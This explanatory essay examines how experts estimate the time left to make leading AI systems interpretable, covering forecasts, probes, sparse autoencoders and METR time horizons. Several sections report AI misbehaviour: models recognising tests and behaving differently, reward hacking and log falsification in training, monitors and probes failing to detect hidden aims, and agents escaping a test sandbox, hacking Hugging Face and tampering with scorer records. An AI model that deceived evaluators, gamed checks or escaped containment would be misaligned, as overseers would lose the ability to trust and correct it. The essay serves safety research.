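# How long until leading AI systems must be interpretable: how experts arrive at two to twenty years

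## What the estimates measure

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, so that people can tell why it produces what it does. Companies train the leading models on data instead of programming them line by line, and even these companies cannot fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Many researchers think this is acceptable for now but won't be once AI passes some level of ability, and that someone must be able to check a system's inner workings before then. Their estimates of how many years that leaves vary widely.

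In April 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was the middle of 2028, a little over two years away, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers that gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, about twenty years from December 2026. The time available to understand these systems depends on which event matters. People with different events in mind can all say that we must understand AI "before it is too late", and they may not notice that they mean different things by it.

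Both figures have already changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a more demanding milestone, AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers, will probably arrive during 2027, which is at most thirteen months away. For the longer figure, a newer edition of the researchers' survey puts the even-odds date at 2042, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report from Portfolio.

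None of these forecasts is about interpretability. No known survey asks experts by what date leading AI systems must be interpretable, and no known source gives "two to twenty years" as an answer. One may exist, but the closest sources measure other things. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in three anonymous rounds, letting them read each other's reasons and revise their answers. The experts rated 24 risks over the next five years on how likely and how severe the harm was, who was exposed and who should deal with it. A thinly traded prediction market on Manifold, *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, estimates how far research has progressed on one old, small model.

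So the range is a reconstruction, in which someone picks a level of AI ability, decides that interpretability has to be in place by then, and borrows another person's forecast of when that ability will arrive. This is risky because small changes in a question can produce large changes in the answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, counts this problem among the main limitations of expert surveys. The survey that gave 2042 for machines able to do every task gave 2098 as the even-odds date for automating every occupation, so anyone who borrows from it has to choose between dates 56 years apart for what sounds like nearly the same event.

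### Looking inside a model

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, contrasts its models with ordinary software. In his example, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer wrote it in. An AI model's behaviour instead comes from training, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs improve. Nobody picks any of those numbers for a reason, so engineers can't look up why a number has the value it does. An engineer who opens the finished model finds very large tables of numbers that together can summarise a financial document, but can't readily see how they do it.

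Companies can and do still test such a model from the outside. These tests are weakest at detecting deception, which is the greatest worry, because a model that had learned to deceive might well behave perfectly during the test. Amodei compares this kind of testing to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. You might learn something from the answer, but you would not want to rely on it.

*Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memorandum from the Federation of American Scientists, describes the aim of interpretability research as finding out why AI systems do what they do and explaining it in terms people can understand. In mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch, researchers try to reverse-engineer the systems' computation.

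Researchers can sometimes interpret an image model by studying its individual neurons, small units in the network that each output a number. For example, they found a neuron that responds to cars and saw that it draws on others that respond to wheels at the bottom, where a car's wheels should be. In language models, most neurons respond to many unrelated words and ideas, because a model stores more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activity across many neurons that each track one recognisable concept, such as "hedging or hesitating".

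The usual tool for finding them is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, simpler network that learns to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. The entries are often features a person can name. Anthropic used one to extract over 30 million features from a mid-sized model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. If so, those features are at most a few per cent of the total.

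*Circuits* are features linked in a series of steps. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. When Amodei wrote, researchers had traced only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a single model to contain millions.

To build a *probe*, researchers record a model's internal activity, label the recordings (this statement was true, that one false), and train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. Probes are easy to build and do not require anyone to understand the whole model. But they detect only what researchers thought to look for, and a probe that works on the labelled examples may be detecting something that merely accompanies falsehood in those examples.

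There is therefore no single moment when interpretability "works". A probe that catches one kind of lie in one model might be ready years before anyone can scan an unfamiliar system for any serious fault, and Amodei wants something closer to that general scan.

### Needed, ready, begun

Three dates get mixed up in this debate. The first is the *deadline*, when interpretability will be needed. People set it at the date they expect a *triggering capability* to arrive, meaning the level of AI ability at which, in their view, going without interpretability becomes unacceptable. They disagree widely about what the trigger should be. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, lists several events people may have in mind when they talk about time running out, including AI taking over AI research, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, and an AI takeover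 that everyone can see.

The second is the *readiness date*, when the tools will be good enough for some stated use. The third is the latest date on which work can begin and still finish in time. Simple subtraction connects them:

- window = deadline − today
- margin = deadline − readiness date
- latest start = deadline − research time − testing time

Suppose the triggering capability is six years off, the research will take five years, and testing the results on real systems will take two more. The window is six years, but the work takes seven, so the latest start was a year ago. If a team begins today, its tools will arrive a year after the systems they were meant for, a margin of −1 year. A team that began the same work three years ago will finish in four years, a margin of two years.

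The two teams have the same deadline and the same window, but one is late and the other is early. A forecast of AI capabilities can estimate at most the length of the window, not whether it is long enough, so we could have six years and already be behind.

The subtraction simplifies the real situation in at least two ways. It treats research time as fixed, though money, people and help from AI can all shorten it. It also treats the tools as useless until they are sufficient, though they improve gradually. Amodei argues that every advance makes more problems detectable, so a margin of minus one year would mean a year with tools that detect only some problems, which is better than detecting none.

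The Federation of American Scientists memorandum makes a similar calculation. It compares five to ten years for reliably understanding models, a figure it takes from Amodei's essay, with human-level AI "by as early as 2027". Counted from 2025, that puts readiness between 2030 and 2035 and the margin between minus three and minus eight years. I find the comparison less convincing because the two dates are different kinds of estimate. The first is one executive's bet on when the tools will probably be good enough, though the memorandum credits it to "AI companies". The second is the earliest date in a forecast, so the resulting margin is near the worst case, but the memorandum presents it as the expected one.

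### What a median date means

Careful forecasters spread probability over many years, with some on 2027, some on 2028, and some left over for "much later" or "never". That spread is a probability distribution, and its median is the date with half the probability before it and half after. If the median is 2047, anyone who plans to be ready exactly then accepts a 50% chance of being late.

Surveys estimate the distribution by asking for a few points on it. One form, from AI Impacts (2022), asks how likely it is that machines able to outdo human workers will exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. Another block of the form gives a probability and asks for the number of years. To combine the answers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) averaged 352 researchers' probabilities for each future year and found where the average reached 50%. Other surveys report the middle respondent's answer. Either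 method can hide wide disagreement. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that some of the individual answers behind the 2047 figure were a few years away and others hundreds.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports more of the distribution than most forecasts do. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the institute defines roughly as affordable AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional at nearly all the work in every desk job. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, about 24 years from December 2026, with a 25% chance by 2039 (about 13 years) and a 75% chance by 2065 (about 39 years).

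The 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, so it leaves out the 20% of cases in which it does not. With those cases included, the chance of AGI is 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date somewhere in the late 2050s. This is rough, because the middle answers to two separate questions need not come from the same person. The short forecasts have conditions too. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, and a slowdown would make their date later.

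The experts' distribution also stretches further after the median than before it, with the 25% point eleven years earlier and the 75% point fifteen years later. Forecasts of this kind are usually skewed this way. One reason, according to a reply the AI Futures Project gave a reader, is that growth in computing power and research staff slows over time, so the same shortfall in progress causes a longer delay later on. The skew makes the median later than the single most likely year. When Kokotajlo's group published its AI 2027 scenario, his median for an explosive acceleration in AI had slipped to 2028, but the year in the title was still his most likely one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

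Medians can also move quickly. Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has raised his chance of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, so his median was 2028 and is now earlier. Eli Lifland's median for AI that replaces human researchers went from about 2030 to 2027 after one report on the pace of work at Anthropic. A gap between two medians can also make a small disagreement look large. Lifland's group thinks that milestone will probably arrive in 2027, while Zvi puts the chance a bit under half. Their medians fall in different years, although their probabilities are close.

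Subtracting the median estimate for readiness from the median estimate for the deadline can give a misleading margin. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to be 2, 6 or 16 years away, and the tools are equally likely to be ready in 4, 5 or 9 years. The medians are 6 and 5, which suggests a margin of one year. But if the two dates are independent, the tools are late in all three combinations with a 2-year deadline, one with a 6-year deadline and none with a 16-year deadline. That is four of the nine combinations, or a 44% chance of missing the deadline.

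Even that sum assumes the two dates are independent, and they probably aren't. AI that automates research could bring both forward, though not necessarily by the same amount. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord raises the possibility that it will speed up programming and capabilities work more than safety work, which would leave people less prepared for any given level of AI than they would have been at a slower pace.

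## Which capability sets the deadline

At least five capabilities are serious candidates for setting the deadline, and AI systems arguably have two of them already. The later ones require better interpretability tools. A lender may only need an explanation of one decision, while trusting a system far more capable than people might require proof that it has no hidden aims.

### Five candidates

The earliest candidate is the use of AI for decisions where somebody can demand a reason. A loan applicant may want to know why a bank refused them, and a military officer may not want to act on a recommendation nobody can explain. The Federation of American Scientists memorandum mostly concerns government and military work. One risk it describes is that a model may keep reasoning from old facts after a government has fallen or an alliance has shifted. An officer who sees only the recommendation can't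 tell that it rests on outdated facts.

Here the tools have to explain single decisions correctly, and asking the model for its reasons isn't enough. Around the end of 2024, language models commonly claimed that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9, and when asked to explain, they gave more arguments for the wrong answer. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how the research lab Transluce found the cause in a small model. Parts of the network associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses were unusually active, and among dates or verses 9.11 does come after 9.9. The model gave the right answer when the activity for dates and verses was suppressed. So researchers can already meet this standard sometimes, at least in a small model when they know what the answer should have been.

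The need for interpretability is fairly weak in these settings, because a bank or an army that can't get an explanation can choose not to use the model and lose only a useful tool. Under the memorandum, federal agencies should prefer more interpretable systems when they buy, but they can still buy others.

Leaving the model out is harder once companies rely on *agents*, models that act on real computer systems without a person approving each step. A person can reject a bad recommendation after reading it, but an agent can delete a database before anyone knows. Since nobody can study every action closely, interpretability tools have to detect most problems while the agent is running. They also have to be inexpensive to run and raise few enough false alarms that staff keep checking them. The tools can miss some faults if each one does limited damage that people can undo.

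That tolerance disappears when AI automates AI research, which some forecasters expect during 2027. A model that writes the training code for its successor could pass on an aim that nobody gave it, and the successor might be better at concealing it. A tool that detects 95% of problems is much less reassuring if a problem it misses carries over into every later model. The natural standard is therefore to rule out hidden aims, at least in the models that do the research.

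The next capability is AI that equals people in nearly all work, which survey respondents tend to place decades away and company leaders much sooner. Amodei sets his deadline at about this level. He expects such systems to be central to the economy and national security and to act with great autonomy, and he considers it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Taken literally, this is a low bar, since researchers already know something about how AI systems work. The general scan he hopes for would be a much higher bar. The argument for the higher bar is that people would no longer do most of the work themselves and would have fewer chances to notice a fault in passing, so the tools would have to rule out serious hidden aims in jobs that nobody had thought to test.

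If AI becomes far more capable than people, humans may not be able to judge its work even when they inspect it directly. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement compares interpretability today with what engineers knew about Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov. They could have explained exactly what each number in it meant. By that standard, the supplement says, the field has achieved less than a thousandth of what it needs, though it admits that nobody calculated this figure. It also guesses that interpretability is between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to handling the big problems. That hundredfold range is too wide to support a date, but even its optimistic end implies a very long way to go. Reading a system's aims perfectly also would not give anyone the means to change them.

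The date and the standard therefore have to come from the same candidate. Pairing the arrival date of automated AI research with the Deep Blue standard gives an alarming margin, but only because that standard is stricter than automated AI research requires.

### Why tests may not be enough

All of this assumes that testing a model from the outside isn't enough. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, presents the usual argument for this before disputing it in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Like Amodei, he grants that a deceptive model could pass its tests. According to the usual argument, faking its internal processes looks much harder, so people have to look inside.

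One of Nanda's readers extends the argument to a safe model and a dangerous one that produce identical results on every test. No analysis of those results can tell the two apart. The dangerous model would be harmless if it also matched the safe one on every other possible input, but testers can try only a few of the inputs a model will meet. This gap matters most if a model can recognise a test, because then the inputs it misbehaves on are the ones testers don't try.

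Models seem to carry some information about whether a prompt is a test, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports training probes on six models to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one of each, the best probe for each model would rank the test prompt higher more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. However, a probe might partly be detecting how test questions are formatted.

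The best-known figure comes from a September 2025 study by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI. It covered an experimental stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. This stretch was part of the training of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The model was tested on whether it would deceive or break rules. Mentions that this might be an alignment test, meaning a test of whether the model does what its developers intend, appeared in its written reasoning in 2% of samples at the start of the stretch and 20.6% at the end. The training had included no such tests.

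A follow-up from OpenAI, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), gives several reasons for caution. The count covers only what the model wrote. When researchers asked it afterwards to tell real transcripts from tests, it had not become significantly better at doing so, so it may have become more inclined to mention tests without getting better at spotting them. In many of the tests, its rate of misbehaviour stayed high or rose as the mentions increased. On tests of ability, mentions of alignment testing stayed at zero throughout. A broader habit did increase on both sorts of test. The paper calls it *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about how something outside the task will grade or watch the model. Later training runs at OpenAI have had the same increase.

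So the 20.6% is not the share of test results that are false, and it doesn't show that the rest are reliable. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo asks how far anyone can trust "the remaining 80%", since a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. Hobbhahn reports that covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted the reasoning about tests from a model's text, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning. *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models* describes a similar comparison on eight openly available models, using four sets of questions about safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. The answers shifted little or not at all. Both results may be right, because Apollo's scenarios give a model something to gain by cheating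 and a question about politics usually doesn't.

One of the OpenAI results shows why people want to look inside the models. In a scenario that tempts the model to falsify a log, the late version from the experimental run metagamed in 54.9% of samples and misbehaved in 95.2%. For the released o3, those figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. Either safety training worked very well, or the model learned to stop writing such thoughts down, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they are still working on a way to tell which. The UK AI Security Institute found a similar puzzle in two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for version 4.5, but it brought the subject up unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for version 4.5.

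Interpretability tools can't yet settle such cases. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, but not to mention tests in its reasoning. The symbol showed them, for every prompt, whether the model had recognised a test. They then used ten probes and two other methods to try to detect this recognition from the model's internal activity before the symbol appeared, and none was reliably better than chance.

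This was meant to be an easy case, which makes the failure more worrying, but the experiment has limits. With no special instructions, the model produced the symbol on 90.8% of questions from a standard multiple-choice exam and on none of the harmful requests in a common safety test. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether the tools could detect that a model had recognised an exam, which may differ from recognising a scenario staged to tempt it into misbehaving. Donnelly and colleagues also built the tools on the original model so that the tools couldn't learn what the symbol meant. Tools fitted to the retrained model might have done better.

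The argument that leading AI systems must be interpretable makes a strong case that testing them from the outside is unreliable, but it gives much less reason to think that tools for looking inside will be any more reliable.

### Nanda's case against a single date

Nanda used to believe that interpretability was the realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and perhaps the only one. He now thinks that no current line of research will reliably evaluate or monitor superintelligence, meaning AI far smarter than people, whether the research tests a system from the outside or examines its internals. By "reliable" he means something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He accepts that outside tests have problems, but objects that people rule them out for those problems without asking whether interpretability has problems just as bad.

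He thinks it does. The tools miss things, partly because sparse autoencoders only approximate a model's activity. Researchers also have no independent record of what a model is really computing, so they have to judge their tools by imperfect substitutes. (Donnelly's group had to train a symbol into a model to get an answer key for a single property.) Alongside some tidy mechanisms, models also seem to contain a huge, messy "long tail" of rules of thumb, special cases and half-learned habits. Nanda guesses that deception would be in the tidy part, but he can't be sure.

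These problems are worst when researchers try to show that something is absent from a model. They learn something important if they find a mechanism for deception, but if they find none, they may have missed it. Nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model would be enough to rule one out. A clever enough model might even learn to arrange its computations so that known tools can't read them.

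Nanda still wants the research to continue, as one of several imperfect safeguards. Probes use little enough compute to run all the time, and they can trigger a more compute-intensive check when they fire. Researchers might also use interpretability to make a model behave as if it were not being tested, or to work out why it did something strange.

A mediocre tool can help a lot if it fails on different cases from the other tools. Suppose a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning misses 10% of harmful actions and a probe misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, only 4% of harmful actions get past both, but if the probe misses everything the monitor misses, 10% still do.

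On this view, there may be no date when interpretability becomes indispensable. Better tools reduce the risk at every stage, and how much they matter depends on what other safeguards exist.

The comments under Nanda's essay are worth taking seriously, though few bring new evidence. One commenter argued that understanding 99.9% of a model would be plenty, because you could run only that part and leave out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Another agreed in principle but knew of no explanation that accounts for more than about 20–50% of even the tiny pieces of a model it covers. Another worry was that an apparently complete explanation could include computations that nobody has understood.

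A different reply lowers the standard. Its author expects a nearly aligned AI that helps to build its successors either to fake good behaviour and pass on its own aims, or to honestly help make each generation better aligned. If so, interpretability only has to show whether deception is high and rising or low and falling, rather than account for every part of the model. This would make the deadline for automated AI research much easier to meet, but it depends on these being the only two outcomes, and on a measure of deception that works on models trying to defeat it.

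Others argued that a model's internal activity is at least better evidence than its words, because AI companies put much more effort into making their models sound friendly than into shaping the activity behind the words. One reader pointed to probes from Apollo that detected strategic deception with 95–99% accuracy. Nanda answered that probes might exceed 99% for a well-studied model in a well-studied domain, but that he would be shocked if they could do so on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations. Agents on real systems will often face such situations.

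The reader who imagined the two identical models gave the reply that bears most directly on dates. If some dangers can't be seen from the outside, detecting them requires interpretability, which has to arrive before the systems that pose them. A portfolio of methods has the same problem if every method in it other than interpretability depends on behaviour. Nanda prefers to monitor what models write as they reason, but that may also become less useful if models stop reasoning in readable text. Some researchers already plan for that by restricting what a model can do, whatever its reasoning.

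Nanda's argument is most convincing against the strictest standard. Introducing a later interview, Wiblin reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious vision of mechanistic interpretability probably dead. If Nanda is right, interpretability may never be ready to rule out hidden aims in superintelligence, however much time researchers have. His essay lists three remaining options: not building such systems, relying on earlier AI to find better methods, or deploying them without reliable safeguards and hoping for the best. He is much less sure about the second than his conclusion might suggest, because he doesn't feel able to predict what thousands of AI researchers would discover.

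His argument is weaker against the lower standards. Detecting most problems in today's agents requires far less than 99.9% reliability, and interpretability might well help.

### Has the deadline already passed?

If the trigger is agents that can act on real systems without supervision, it arrived no later than July 2026. That month, OpenAI was testing models' hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic had similar escapes, and that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across the major companies.

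These agents' behaviour is weak evidence that we needed interpretability by mid-2026, because interpretability is most valuable when a model hides what it is doing, and they mostly didn't. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tampered with records to fool the automatic scorer, but only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. Some wrote that what they were doing might be unauthorised, but carried on.

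The failures were more ordinary. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and that it learned of the break-in about a week late. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs that the company missed or didn't act on. For example, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June and staff traced the activity to agents in a hacking evaluation, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run. Even a perfect reading of the agents' internals would not have helped much if people had responded to it as they did to the alarm.

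Better containment would probably have prevented the break-in, since the agents needed a route to the internet to reach Hugging Face. Better monitoring might have stopped it early. OpenAI claims that the system it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement in hindsight, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation. But the claim is consistent with what METR and Redwood found in the transcripts.

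The case for interpretability is stronger in the weeks before the incident. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had. The company found that elaborate cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had rewarded it. If interpretability tools had detected this tendency as it formed, OpenAI could have changed the training. But the company found the pattern afterwards by reading the model's written reasoning, so even here a text monitor might have been enough.

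The incident therefore supports an early deadline for containment and monitoring much more than for interpretability. But the next such model may not write its plans down so openly, and even when a model does, its reasons can be hard to establish. OpenAI says a main cause of the attack was the search for solutions to the test, while Greenblatt reports that agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. METR now wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind their most serious incidents and how training produced those motives, and an agent's own account of its reasons may not be enough for that.

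## From capability trends to a date

Automated AI research is probably the nearest of the candidates that AI systems haven't reached yet. To estimate when it will arrive, forecasters extrapolate from something measurable that has grown steadily, usually METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which a model should succeed at a given rate. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though it will usually work several times faster than the expert.

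If the horizon doubles at a steady rate, finding the date takes one line of arithmetic:

- months to target = doubling time × log2(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings. Going from 16 hours to 128 hours takes three doublings, or one year if each takes four months.

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success and 3.1 hours at 80%. Two convenient targets are a month of full-time work (167 hours) and a year (2,000 hours). METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that the horizon has doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly shortening to every four months in 2024. The dates below count from April 2026, when Anthropic announced the model.

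| Present horizon | Target | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | work-month | 14 months (mid-2027) | 24 months (spring 2028) |
| 16 hours (50% success) | work-year | 28 months (August 2028) | 49 months (spring 2030) |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | work-year | 37 months (spring 2029) | 65 months (autumn 2031) |

Eight of those months have passed, so as of December 2026 the window is between six months and just under five years. Every figure in the table comes from the same model and formula.

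### A blurred starting point

METR gives each model over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled people on most of them. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from how long a task takes people. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50% or 80%. To locate that point, METR needs long tasks that the model fails, and it is running out of them. It warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

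The problem was already visible in February, with Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's central estimate of that model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, which is 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months and 26 if it doubles every seven. David Rein of METR has insisted that the organization is serious when it warns about noise in its estimates.

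Others have tried to estimate horizons beyond the 16-hour limit from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts Mythos Preview's jump on the index into a 50% horizon of 87 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, AI would have passed the work-month in August 2026 and would reach the work-year in October 2027. The 87-hour figure is a guess, because the conversion assumes that the earlier relationship between the index and the horizon still holds for a model that broke the trend. The 16-hour figure is also a guess, since METR offers it only as a minimum. At the start of September, METR's chart still had no model newer than Mythos Preview, and it had never included GPT-5.5.

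Small errors in the starting point barely change the dates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. That moves the dates in the table by one to two months. A tenfold error would move them by 13 or 23 months.

### Four months or seven

The evidence for the faster rate has grown since METR first suggested it. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, finds that horizons grow about tenfold a year, doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with threefold a year before 2024.

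Epoch's index supports this. It has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, horizons double every 4.3 months on Epoch's figure and every 3.7 months on OpenAI's. This evidence is not fully independent, because the rule of thumb comes from METR's measurements.

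The argument for a slower rate is that the fast years may have had a temporary cause. Companies used to use little of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount many times over without raising the total much. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. *METR Time Horizons* therefore predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The capability indexes show no slowdown so far, so if the prediction is right, the slowdown should come in 2027.

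METR's curve-fitting can't settle whether time horizons will keep growing exponentially. An exponential curve fits the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line does. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which looks exponential at first and then levels off, because it has seen no evidence of slowing. But it adds that when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings. Today's data might therefore look the same even if horizons were going to level off in 2029.

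### How reliable, and how long

Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Requiring 80% success therefore adds 3.4 doublings, or 14 months at the fast rate and 24 at the slow one. A stricter standard would add more, but METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks.

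Succeeding half the time is enough when someone can easily check the result and rerun the model. If attempts were independent, four of them would give a 94% chance of at least one success, but real attempts aren't independent. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, so even with perfect checking and unlimited retries it would have completed only about two-thirds of them.

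For software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a 50% horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

This matters for interpretability because some parts of AI research are easier to check than others. Researchers can easily measure whether new training code runs faster, but they can't yet reliably tell whether a training method leaves a hidden aim in the model. The low standard may therefore be enough to automate capabilities research well before AI can do safety research.

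Opinions on the target length have also changed. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project cut the horizon he requires for an automated coder from three years to one, which by itself brings the date forward by six or eleven months. He argues in part that AI only has to improve fast enough that the tasks it needs to do next are always shorter than its horizon, so it doesn't need to manage every long task. In the AI Futures Project's account of why the two disagree, his colleague Eli Lifland says he doesn't fully understand this argument.

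There may be no time horizon long enough to show that AI can do a person's job. METR gives three reasons why an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do a day of anyone's work. Its human testers know as little about the project as a new hire does. The tasks come mostly from software and related fields. They also have clear goals that a program can score, while most jobs involve other people and results that are hard to grade. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that few of the tasks penalise mistakes or require the model to economise on scarce resources. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

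METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, although at very different levels. If messy work follows the same pattern, a time horizon that is ten times shorter there delays the date by only 3.3 doublings. That assumption is the weak point of the argument, and until this autumn there was little public data to test it.

### What companies' own records add

In September 2026 OpenAI began publishing how often its agents succeed at the research tasks its staff give them. Its November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates that agents complete 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. These figures suggest that the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, is below three hours, compared with METR's estimate of 16 hours or more for an older Anthropic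 model.

Naam uses the same data to argue that the famous charts are misleading. At 80% success, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine at Google. He estimates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark are 33 times too high for OpenAI. If the formula starts from his 16 minutes in October 2026, a horizon of one work-year is 12.9 doublings away. That would come in early 2031 at the fast rate and in spring 2034 at the slow one.

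He also thinks the fast rate is wrong. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or the original AI 2027 scenario would predict. He therefore thinks the gap is widening, and if he is right, even 2034 is too early.

But in OpenAI's data, the task length at which agents succeed 23% of the time more than doubled between March and October. They completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. The 80% horizon may lag because it also reflects failures unrelated to length. If one request in five is impossible as written, a model must complete all the others to reach 80%, however short the tasks are. Naam raised his OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and broken tools, and says his conclusions hold despite the uncertainty in that adjustment.

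The success rates may also mislead in either direction, because staff choose what to delegate and their choices may have changed as the agents improved. The rates understate progress if staff hand over harder work every month, and overstate it if staff have learned to delegate what agents are good at. Success also varies widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. Agents succeed at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, but only 25% of requests to write code for running finished models.

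Naam has much better evidence that real work is far behind the benchmark than that it is falling further behind. His evidence for a widening gap comes from a few months of data at one success rate. The existing gap alone would add about 20 months at the fast rate, or 35 at the slow one.

### Measuring the speed-up instead

Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept much of this criticism of time horizons. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calls the weaknesses of its old method "huge". It now gives the most weight to *coding uplift*, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI gives no help, so the method tracks the uplift minus one and assumes that this difference doubles at a steady rate.

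Kokotajlo's middle estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

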